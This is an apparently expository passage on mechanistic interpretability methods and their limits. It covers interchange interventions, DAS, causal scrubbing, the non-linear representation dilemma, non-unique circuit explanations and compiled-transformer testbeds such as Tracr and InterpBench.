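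Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two are related in the same way as the last two. The answer for (A, A, B, B) is "true" because both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, C) it is "false". They compared three causal models that all solve the task. The model that computes both equalities reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while no mapping to whole neurons did better than 0.73. The model that stores only the identity of the first object never got above 0.55, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. The third model, which computes only the first equality, reached 0.99, but this doesn't count against the first model because a network that computes both equalities also computes the first.

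The second experiment used BERT, an older language model that the researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differ by one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and a negation reverses the answer. A causal model with one variable for the negation and another for whether the first word implies the second reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9. The researchers then learned a second rotation inside the subspace for the word relation, which split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. At that layer, BERT stored the two words separately, like the network with three slots, and had not computed how they were related. When the researchers tried to split the equality network's subspace the same way, the score stayed near 0.50, so that network had computed an equality.

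The BERT result is the more instructive of the two. The sketch scored perfectly even though one of its boxes was mislabeled, and only an extra experiment revealed the error. A cruder causal model that tracked only the first word scored 0.96, so a good sketch and a poor one can have similar scores when the output has two values.

### Resampling what the sketch calls irrelevant

In an interchange intervention, researchers change one variable and check whether the output changes as predicted. They can also use causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, to change everything that shouldn't matter according to the sketch and check whether the output stays the same.

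In the addition example, sketch A implies that $L$ depends only on $a+b$. For the base (1, 2, 3), the researcher can copy $L$ from any input whose first two digits add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8). She can copy the activations that carry $c$ from any input that ends in 3, and the activations of components outside the sketch from random inputs. If sketch A is right, the network still outputs 6. If $L$ instead holds $b+c$, the copied value is 11 and the network outputs 12.

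For a flowchart with many steps, the resampling works backwards from the output, so the activations copied into one step may come from a run that already had activations copied into it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines these nested swaps as recursive interchange interventions. The final score is the share of the network's normal performance that remains after the resampling.

Causal scrubbing disturbs the whole network at once, so it also tests the claim that nothing outside the circuit matters, which a single swap mostly doesn't test. Its weakness is that vague sketches score well. If a sketch specifies only that $L$ depends on $a$, $b$ and $c$, the researcher can copy $L$ only from inputs with the same three digits, so almost nothing changes and the sketch passes. A good score therefore means little unless the sketch allowed a lot of resampling. Coarse outputs can hide errors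 here too. Because 6 and 12 are both even, the copy from (0, 3, 8) would reveal nothing if the researcher saw only whether the output was odd or even.

### What probes and ablation miss

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. If a probe can predict $a+b$ from $L$, then $L$ contains enough information to compute $a+b$. But the probe would succeed just as well if $L$ held $a$ and $b$ separately, or if no later layer used $L$.

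Geiger and colleagues compared probing and swapping on a harder version of the sentence task, with pairs built from phrases such as "every baker" and "no bread". Their causal model computes the relation between each phrase in one sentence and its counterpart in the other, then combines these relations step by step. For the relation between the object phrases, probes recovered the information from nearly every location tested, even after a correction for how easily a probe can learn arbitrary labels. Swapping activations had the predicted effect at only a few locations, the best of them in BERT's fourth layer.

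The researchers also looked for the largest group among 1,000 examples in which every swap between two members had the predicted result. For most of the relations in the causal model, this group was a significant part of the sample in BERT, which got 88% of the task right, and much smaller in an older kind of network that got 46% right. The researchers concluded that BERT follows the causal model only partially.

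Ablation shows whether the network uses a component, but not what the component holds. Deleting $L$ would damage the adding network whether it follows sketch A or sketch B. Ablation can also miss components that matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal case in which a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Setting one copy to zero doesn't change the output, because the other is enough. A circuit made of either copy alone is therefore perfectly faithful. A swap shows that the first copy matters. When the input is 0 and the researcher writes a 1 into the first copy, the network outputs 1, while a circuit without that copy predicts 0.

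Swaps can also miss a variable that the network stores in two copies. When the input is 1 and the researcher writes a 0 into the first copy, the second keeps the output at 1. A sketch with a single variable for the input would fail this test at either copy, even though the network contains that variable, and would pass only if the researcher swapped both copies together.

### The dispute over subspace patching

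DAS searches a very large space of directions for one that gives the predicted outputs, and the direction it finds may not be one the network normally uses. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda called this an "interpretability illusion".

A network with three neurons can show the effect. For an input $x$, the neurons hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals $x$. The first neuron has no effect on the output. The second can affect it but is always zero on ordinary inputs, so on those inputs the third alone determines the output. With a base input of 3 and a source input of 5, swapping along the direction halfway between the first two neurons changes the base activations from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2 + 3 = 5, as a sketch with a variable for $x$ predicts, but the third neuron still holds 3. The swap changes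 the output because it uses the difference in the first neuron to activate the second, which is normally zero.

Makelov and colleagues reported the same thing in a language model, on the task with John and Mary and on recalling facts. They suggested that it explains why editing a fact can work in layers where other methods don't locate the fact. They didn't reject subspace patching altogether, and described a case where it succeeded and they knew from earlier work on the circuit where to look.

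Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, replied in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers explanations everyone would accept. They also argued that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The three-neuron example partly supports both sides. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as setting aside a separate subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour, and the first neuron belongs there. But DAS is trained only to match outputs, and swapping the third neuron matches them no better than swapping the misleading direction, so training won't reliably choose the right one. On the other hand, a variable spread over many neurons will usually have some part that doesn't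 affect later layers, so finding such a part doesn't prove that the result is an illusion.

Two further checks separate the directions in this example. First, the researcher can remove the unread part of the direction and repeat the swap. Only the second neuron remains, and it is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. The effect of the third neuron would survive this check. Second, she can check whether the activations after the swap ever occur naturally. Here they don't, because the second neuron is never 1 on an ordinary input. This second check is harder to interpret in a large model, because even a legitimate swap can produce a combination of activations that no real input would.

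### Rival sketches and untrained networks

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used rival sketches to study Meta's open language model Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months in a circle, so one natural sketch is that it moves six places round the circle. The rival sketch is that it adds 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14, as in any other sum, and then converts 14 to February.

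DAS alone could not decide between the two sketches. At the last token, it found the starting month just before one part of layer 18 (IIA above 95%) and the resulting month just after it (IIA near 100%), which is consistent with both. So the researchers copied the activations from month questions into plain sums of the form "a + b =". If the model had moved round the circle, the copied activations would contain February but not 14. The model gave the month question's ordinary sum in over 60% of cases (counting some in which it added 100, so that 14 came out as 114), and it never answered with a month. Questions with the same answer, September, but different sums, 9 and 21, produced different numbers. Probes could find the circle at the token for the starting month, but the evidence is strong that the model didn't add by moving round it.

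Another control is to run the whole analysis on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to track the emotions in the photographs, because it ran a great many comparisons without correcting for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating an analysis on $B$ copies of the network with randomised weights. If $m$ of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

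$$p=\frac{1+m}{B+1}$$

estimates how easily a score that high could arise by chance. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Comparing probes on a trained network with probes on randomised copies is a demanding test. In the paper's experiment, probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the encoding of each word and remains after passing through random layers, but the results don't support the claim that the trained layers computed it.

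Geiger and colleagues ran a similar check on DAS, using untrained networks that were right half the time on the equality task. DAS couldn't raise the IIA of small networks above chance. But the IIA rose when they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because the search had far more random structure to choose from. They took this as evidence that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". That seems too strong, since the IIA did rise in the wide networks. Large language models have thousands of dimensions in every layer, so a high IIA in one needs its own untrained control. This control matters more when the mapping has more freedom, and there are proofs that an unrestricted mapping makes the test trivial.

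### Held-out pairs and error bars

A learned rotation can also overfit its training pairs. The 2023 DAS experiments measure IIA on those same pairs, so their scores may be somewhat too high. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses separate sets of pairs for fitting, choosing settings and final scoring. Its smaller experiments also give equal weight to pairs that change the variable and pairs that don't, because a location with no effect gets all of the second kind right.

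PLOT is mainly meant to find variables faster than DAS alone, which has to learn a new rotation for every layer it tries. PLOT first records how swapping each variable changes the causal model's output, and how swapping each candidate place changes the network's output. It then matches the two sets of effects using optimal transport, which pairs up two collections with the least total mismatch. DAS then needs to search only the best matches.

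Chang and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with multiple-choice questions. Their causal model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. The full search reached an average IIA of 0.896 in about 510 minutes, and the guided search reached 0.875 in 25. In the one run for which they list locations, both searches placed the answer's position in layer 17, but the full search placed the letter in layer 20 and the guided search placed it in layer 24. Their average scores for the letter were almost identical (0.870 and 0.869). The residual stream carries information forward from layer to layer, so the letter may well be present in both layers. A high IIA therefore doesn't show that a variable sits in one layer rather than another.

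Papers usually report IIA as a single number, although it comes from a limited sample of pairs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds error bars. For $n$ pairs drawn at random and a number of pairs fixed in advance, the measured score lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. To know an IIA to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, a researcher needs 738 pairs, and to know it to within one point she needs about 18,400. This bound fails if she keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore also gives intervals that remain valid however often she looks. The more efficient version showed that one simplified model of a digit-recognising network had an IIA of at least 0.90 after 64 trials, where a simpler method needed 1,141.

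Choosing the best result from many attempts also inflates the score. A researcher who tries 20 layers and reports the highest IIA needs a wider interval than one who chose the layer beforehand. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error $\delta$ by the number of attempts.

Even a precisely measured IIA depends on which swaps are tested. In the same experiment, each trial swapped a random selection of the simplified model's 256 units between two images. With the same network and simplified model, the IIA was 0.990 when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped and 0.689 when the chance was 50%. Asiaee therefore recommends reporting results for several kinds of swap, and distinguishes estimating a score from identifying the right causal model; more trials help only with the estimate.

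## What the mathematics says a passed test can show

Suppose a researcher tests every possible swap and her flowchart reaches an IIA of 100%. The score has no sampling error, but she still has to decide what it means. The theory of causal abstraction defines when a flowchart is a correct simplified description of a network, and researchers can use that definition to prove what a perfect score implies and what it leaves open.

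### Two routes to the same answer

The definition compares two ways of working out what happens after an intervention. Sketch A of the adding network adds $a$ and $b$ before it adds $c$. Suppose the network stores $a + b$ at $L$ as an activation twice as large as the sum, and the researcher sets $L$ to 18 while $c$ is 3. She can let the network finish and read its output as a number, 12. Or she can translate the activation of 18 into a sum of 9 and let the sketch add 3, which also gives 12. The sketch is an abstraction of the network if the two results agree for every intervention she considers.

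Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, write this condition as

$$Q_H\circ\tau_X=\tau_Y\circ Q_L.$$

Here $Q_L$ is a computation in the network, such as producing the output after someone sets $L$, and $Q_H$ is the matching computation in the sketch. The function $\tau_X$ translates the computation's inputs from activations to the sketch's variables, and $\tau_Y$ does the same for its outputs. The equation holds when translating and then computing (the left side) gives the same result as computing and then translating (the right side). Lorenz and Tull show that several competing definitions are special cases of this equation, and add that researchers have not agreed on which definition suits which situation.

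An exact abstraction satisfies the equation for every intervention in a stated set, but its translation may mix all the activations. A constructive abstraction must also read each variable from a separate group of neurons. The network that stores two inputs rotated by 20 degrees fails this condition because both of its neurons mix the inputs, but it passes once DAS has undone the rotation. This is called a distributed abstraction, in which a reversible function recodes each layer and the recoded layer must meet the constructive condition. In an approximate abstraction, the two routes may disagree to a limited extent, for example on a small share of interventions.

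A high IIA from DAS supports an approximate, distributed abstraction, and only for interventions that copy activations from other inputs. Because the test compares only final outputs, even an IIA of 100% doesn't show that the intermediate variables can be translated as the sketch requires. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also points out that full causal abstraction requires a causal justification for every component an explanation leaves out, and IIA doesn't check for one.

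An exact, constructive abstraction also guarantees less than the word "implements" suggests. The network that keeps $a$, $b$ and $c$ in three slots stores neither sketch's intermediate sum, yet both sketches are exact, constructive abstractions of it. If the translation adds the two relevant slots, both routes give the same result whatever values those slots are set to. The definition guarantees that the rest of the network responds to the two slots only through their sum.

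### A mapping that can match anything

In the equation, $\tau$ can be any translation, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test trivial. They make five assumptions:

1. One can number the possible inputs, as one can with all finite strings of text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
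3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable in the sketch its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the sketch when nobody intervenes.

Given these assumptions, every sketch has a reversible mapping under which it scores 100%. Sutter and colleagues summarise this as showing that any network can be matched to any algorithm, but the fifth assumption limits the result to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. This is still a problem, because the test is meant to tell those algorithms apart.

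The adding network shows how the proof works. Different inputs give different activations, so each activation identifies its input. The mapping recodes the layer so that every coordinate identifies the input by itself. A single real number has room for this information because there are more real numbers than items in any numbered list. One of the coordinates can then represent the intermediate sum, because the input determines that sum.

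A swap copies the source's serial number into that coordinate and leaves the base's serial number in the others. No ordinary run of the network produces this combination, so whoever builds the mapping can choose which activation it translates back to. Sketch A predicts 12 for this swap, and a mapping built for sketch A translates the combination to an activation from which the later layers output 12. A mapping built for sketch B translates it to one that leads to 13. In both cases, the later layers only read out an answer that the mapping has already computed.

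The fifth assumption matters only when the base and the source are the same input. In that case the swap changes nothing and translating back undoes the recoding, so the network's output stays the same.

The second assumption is less demanding than it looks. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies it with probability one if its numbers have unlimited precision. Real computers round their numbers, so the proof describes an idealised network. The proof also shows only that a mapping exists, but a researcher has to learn one from a limited number of examples.

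### Sketches of tasks that a model can't do

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such mappings by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it. One set of experiments used Pythia, a family of small language models available at many stages of training. The task resembles the one with John and Mary. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The sketch uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

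With random weights, Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The two smallest can't do the task even after full training. In the largest, the most complex mapping scored close to 100% throughout training, although the model began to answer correctly only around step 3,000.

The theorem doesn't cover models that fail the task, so this is separate evidence, but the proof suggests an explanation. A model's own wrong answer constrains the mapping only when the base and source sentences are identical, which almost never happens when they are drawn at random.

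These perfect scores depended on familiar names. The test sentences were new, but their names had also appeared in the examples used to train the mapping. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer match the sketch to the random version of the largest model. The trained version still scored 100%. Testing on new names separated the model that could do the task from the one that couldn't, which testing on new sentences alone had failed to do.

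Testing the mapping on new inputs is not always enough, however. In a task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are related in the same way, small networks with random weights scored above 80% on inputs outside the mapping's training data. A random network preserves most of the information in its input, so a powerful mapping can presumably learn to compare the objects itself.

Some sketches failed even with the non-linear mapping. One stores only the identity of the first object, and its IIA stayed near 50%. With 1,000 training pairs, the mapping reached over 99% on those same pairs, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%. The activations did seem to contain the information about the first object. Sutter and colleagues think the mapping was too small to represent the complicated function in their proof. A sketch can therefore fail a non-linear test more because of the mapping's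 size than because of the network.

### What a linear mapping restores

A rotation gives the researcher far less freedom. DAS swaps activations along the same directions for every pair of inputs, so she can't choose each result separately. In a layer of 16 neurons, 64 numbers are enough to specify a subspace of 8 directions. If hundreds of thousands of swaps produce the results the sketch predicts, the later layers must be performing part of the computation.

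This protection weakens as layers get wider. Specifying half the directions in a layer of 1,024 neurons takes 262,144 numbers. This is consistent with Geiger and colleagues' finding that IIA rose in very wide untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues found that IIA with a linear mapping sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, and they suggest that linear mappings may also learn part of the task.

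Their clearest evidence for linear mappings comes from networks they had trained to follow a chosen sketch. The input is three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair and at least one outer pair match. Two sketches always give this answer. One checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "true" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether at least one outer pair matches, and answers "true" if both checks succeed.

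With a linear mapping, the sketch a network had been trained on scored about 100%, while the wrong sketch scored about 75% in one case and 65% in the other. With a non-linear mapping, both sketches passed with almost the same score.

This is good evidence that linear mappings can tell rival sketches apart, but the training had placed each variable in its own block of neurons, so the linear assumption was true by design. In an ordinary network, a researcher who uses DAS assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. If a sketch scores badly, either the sketch is wrong or the network stores the variable in some other way.

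Some curved representations avoid this problem. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A circle lies in a plane, so DAS can swap the whole plane. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, are a harder case. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that they store sequences in a fundamentally non-linear way.

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear mapping may miss a variable that the network uses, while a non-linear one may itself perform the computation that the sketch attributes to the network, and nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow. In the largest Pythia model, the linear mapping's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most complex mapping scored high throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines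 them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't formally justify the inference. They advise deciding case by case.

Without settling the dilemma, a researcher can still learn something by scoring a rival sketch with the same kind of mapping. If both sketches reach 100%, the result gives her no reason to prefer either. If one reaches 100% and the other 70%, the freedom of the mapping alone can't explain the difference, although one sketch may still be easier to fit than the other.

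### Counting the explanations that pass

Restricting the mapping helps rule out wrong sketches, but it doesn't narrow them to one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* asks whether interpretability methods are identifiable, meaning that their criteria single out one explanation of a behaviour. The researchers trained networks small enough that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. Their first example network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

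In the top-down search, the researchers tested only two of the 56 formulas of the permitted depth that build XOR from simpler logic gates. After discarding redundant mappings, they found 159 with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each of the two formulas. The bottom-up search found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates, making 45,543 labelled circuits in total.

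As the researchers widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 8 to 3,700 in the top-down search and from 38 to 910,000 in the bottom-up search, excluding networks in which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The two searches count different things, so the smaller top-down numbers are not evidence in favour of sketches.

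These totals make the disagreement look larger than it is. The researchers treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network with spare copies of a variable may contain both. A wrong explanation also has few chances to fail on XOR. Apart from some added noise, there are only four inputs, which make 16 pairs of base and source, and two possible output values.

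When the researchers trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates, with no significant change after that. Richer tasks therefore reduce the number of explanations, while larger networks increase it. Large language models are huge and perform very rich tasks, and nobody knows which effect is stronger in them.

The researchers also tried a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. Each could form the end of a circuit for the whole network if the first half also contains a valid circuit, but the first half was too large to search.

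One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. The researchers found that simplicity did not single one out in their networks, and they ask whether one extra node is really a reason to dismiss an entirely different account. "Smallest circuit" is also ambiguous. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show this with six components whose outputs a network combines by XOR. For inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the components compute

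$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0,$$

where $\oplus$ stands for XOR. Two equal terms cancel, so the network's output is just $x_2$. Each circuit in the table also outputs $x_2$, and each is minimal in a different sense.

| Kind of minimal circuit | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
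| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | $v_1$ |

The last two circuits suggest different explanations. In one, the network copies $x_2$, and in the other, it combines $x_1$ with $x_1\oplus x_2$ so that $x_1$ cancels out. The first explanation is shorter, but the full network uses all of these components, and nothing in its computation makes the shorter explanation the correct one.

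### Explanations that can all be true

Some researchers would answer that an explanation need not be unique. On a pragmatic view, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses, an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network. The paper compares the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. It also applies this view to the dispute over subspace patching. Wu and colleagues argued, among other things, that directions found by DAS remain useful for prediction and manipulation even if they activate a normally dormant pathway. On this reading, the two sides wanted different things from an explanation.

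The three-slot network supports part of this reply. Sketches A and B are both exact abstractions of it, and both correctly predict the effect of overwriting the slots they refer to. They conflict only if a researcher adds that the network computes one sum rather than the other. The mistake would be in that added claim, which no swap had tested.

This defence works less well for someone who wants to change the network. Suppose she wants to remove a capability, finds a mapping with a perfect score and deletes the neurons in it. If a second mapping, to other neurons, also had a perfect score, the capability may survive. She therefore needs to know whether there are other true explanations besides the one she found.

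Sun and Toneva respond to the problem by asking a narrower question. They try to determine whether two models work in the same way, without describing how either one works. They compare activations using the method that separated sorting from counting, and make the variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models (early language models from OpenAI) and Pythia models use different circuits for the task with John and Mary. Sun and Toneva's similarity score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families but only 0.13 between them. The method can't supply a flowchart, and someone must first have found the right circuit, but researchers who use it don't have to choose among thousands of explanations that all pass.

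### How hard circuits are to find

The best mathematical argument for starting with a sketch is that searching for a circuit without one can take too long. In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of this search are computationally intractable. In the worst case, the time required grows so fast with the size of the network that no computer could finish the search on a large model.

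A model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads has 144 heads, which form $2^{144}$ candidate sets, or about $2\times10^{43}$, so researchers can't try them all. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, existing methods instead decide whether to include each component by estimating its individual effect. This assumes that examining a component alone reveals its importance, which is false if the network has a backup copy of it.

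Some weaker goals take little computation. Hadad and colleagues count how often a search has to check whether a candidate circuit is still faithful. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, while finding a locally minimal one may take a number that grows with the square of that size. For a million components, the first takes roughly 20 checks and the second up to a trillion. But the faster search guarantees very little, and in the example with six components it could return five of them.

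The checks themselves can be expensive too, depending on what they are meant to establish. Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use verification software to prove that a circuit $C$ and the full network $G$ stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of each other on every input in a continuous region $\mathcal{Z}$:

$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta\quad\text{for all } z\in\mathcal{Z}.$$

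In their experiments on image models, even tiny changes to the input could break the faithfulness of circuits that had passed tests on sampled inputs. A proof of this kind removes that weakness, but it covers only the circuit's outputs, not what its parts mean.

### Whether this favours flowcharts

The hardness results show that a researcher needs to assume something before she searches, but it doesn't have to be a flowchart. She could assume that the circuit is small, that variables lie along directions, or that important components have visible effects on their own. Bottom-up methods already rely on assumptions like these.

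A flowchart by itself makes the search larger. If it has two variables, each of the 144 heads can belong to the first, the second or neither, which gives $3^{144}$ possible mappings, or about $5\times10^{68}$. To make the search manageable, the researcher has to add an assumption about the network's layout, which the flowchart doesn't provide. If she assumes that each variable sits in a single head, she has only 288 swaps to try, two for each head. But a bottom-up search also becomes manageable, needing only 144 ablations, if she assumes that every important head matters on its own.

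A flowchart does provide a specific guess, and checking a guess is often much easier than finding an answer from scratch. Once the researcher has both a flowchart and a mapping, a few hundred swaps can show that they are wrong. This helps when she has good reason to expect the steps in her flowchart, for instance because the task can't be done without them. It helps less when the steps are guesses about method, because she then has to search through possible algorithms instead of possible circuits. Even for XOR, with two inputs, there were 56 formulas to choose from.

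The proofs also concern the worst case, which includes networks that no training process would produce. They leave open whether trained networks are much easier to search.

Hardness also makes non-uniqueness more difficult to notice. Researchers could count the explanations for XOR only because their networks had a handful of neurons. In a large model, a researcher stops when she finds an explanation that passes, whichever direction she searched from, and she cannot count the others that would have passed.

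## Evidence from networks whose algorithm is known or fully worked out

Researchers rarely know whether a functional sketch of a language model is right, so they can't count how often their methods catch a wrong one. They can count this for systems they already understand, either because people built them to a design or because they are small trained networks that researchers have since analyzed almost completely. Researchers can use the built systems to test whether a method finds a structure known to be there, and the small trained networks to see what structure training produces when nobody imposes one and how well people guess it.

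### A chip with a known design

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502 computer chip as if it were a brain. The chip was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version was used in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which made it possible to simulate every transistor. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

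Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated MOS 6502 microprocessor, by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. Someone who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude from the last group that some transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong.

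The chip has no part dedicated to playing Donkey Kong or any other game. It repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, using general-purpose parts such as registers, which hold numbers, and adders. Every game is a sequence of such instructions. A damaged adder presumably stops one game and not another because only the first needs the affected operation before its first frame. The measurements were accurate, but the games don't correspond to divisions inside the chip. An interpretability researcher who builds one set of prompts per task and ablates attention heads could be misled in the same way, because her tasks may not correspond to divisions inside the model.

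Recording the chip's activity was misleading in a similar way. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting that brightness. Compressing all the activity into a few signals did recover two real variables, the chip's clock and the signal that separates reading from writing, but finding them revealed little about how the chip processes information.

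Jonas and Kording suggest that better theories would have helped, since anyone who knew that the chip has adders could have looked for them. This is an argument for starting from a functional decomposition, but they didn't try it. They add that such a search would also need a strong understanding of binary encoding and control over the inputs to one part of the chip, which means the decomposition needs a mapping to the circuit. The chip is also an unusually favourable case, because engineers designed it in modules and named them.

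### Compiling a program into a transformer

A transformer with a known algorithm is a closer stand-in for a language model. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 around the operations a transformer can perform. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation picks out positions by a yes-or-no rule and averages their values, as an attention head does.

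One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It marks each letter 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to each position. For "xacx" the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Another program sorts a list without duplicates. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller and uses that count as the number's new position, counting from 0. In the list [3, 1, 2], two numbers are smaller than 3, so 3 moves to the end.

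Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph of operations.
2. It lists the values each variable could take.
3. It translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own set of directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others.
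6. It writes out the weights.

The resulting network is like Cummins's assembly line, in which each step has its own part, and no two variables share a direction. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. Trained networks are quite different, so a method that works only on compiled networks could look excellent when tested on them.

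Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze the original weights and trained a single compression matrix to match both the network's output and its activations at every layer. The letter-counting network shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing worse. The sorting network also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its activations no longer matched the original ones. Their average similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

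The mismatch came from the variable for each number's target position. The compiler had given every possible position its own direction, but the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single quantity. The flowchart, count and then move, may well have survived, but its original mapping onto the network had not, so a researcher who looked for the original directions might have wrongly rejected a correct flowchart. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for compression, because the compiler's labels no longer describe the network exactly.

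### Training a network to follow a flowchart

Interchange intervention training uses the same swaps as a test of a sketch, but adjusts the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the causal model's predictions. The quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\bigl(A_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\,N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)\bigr),$$

with the same symbols as in the formula for IIA. The correction flows back through the run on the base and the run on the source, so it changes both how the network computes the variable and how later layers use it.

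*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes a network in which two neurons compute whether two inputs, $p$ and $q$, are both 1. The first neuron holds $0.45p+0.05q$, the second holds $0.05p+0.5q$, and the network outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1. The network is correct on all four inputs. The first neuron is meant to represent $p$ and the second $q$, but each also depends slightly on the other input. Combining the first neuron's value from (1, 0) with the second's from (0, 1) should give "true", since both variables are then 1, but the sum is 0.95 and the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, for an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81.25%. A single training update raises the IIA to 100% without changing the network's outputs when no values are swapped.

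Gupta and colleagues found that this method never swaps the parts of the network that the flowchart leaves out, so those parts can still affect the output. Suppose a network should compute $3x+2$, and the part assigned to the flowchart does exactly that. Of two other parts, one could add $x$ and the other subtract it. They cancel in every swap during training, but swapping only one of them changes the answer. In the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained this way, parts outside the circuit often did affect the output, even though every network reached 100% IIA.

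Their stricter version also swaps the leftover parts and penalises any resulting change in the output. They used it to make InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. The flowcharts for 85 of them came from RASP programs, and the other came from a simplified account of how GPT-2 does the task with John and Mary. The weights in these networks are distributed much more like those of normally trained networks than Tracr's are.

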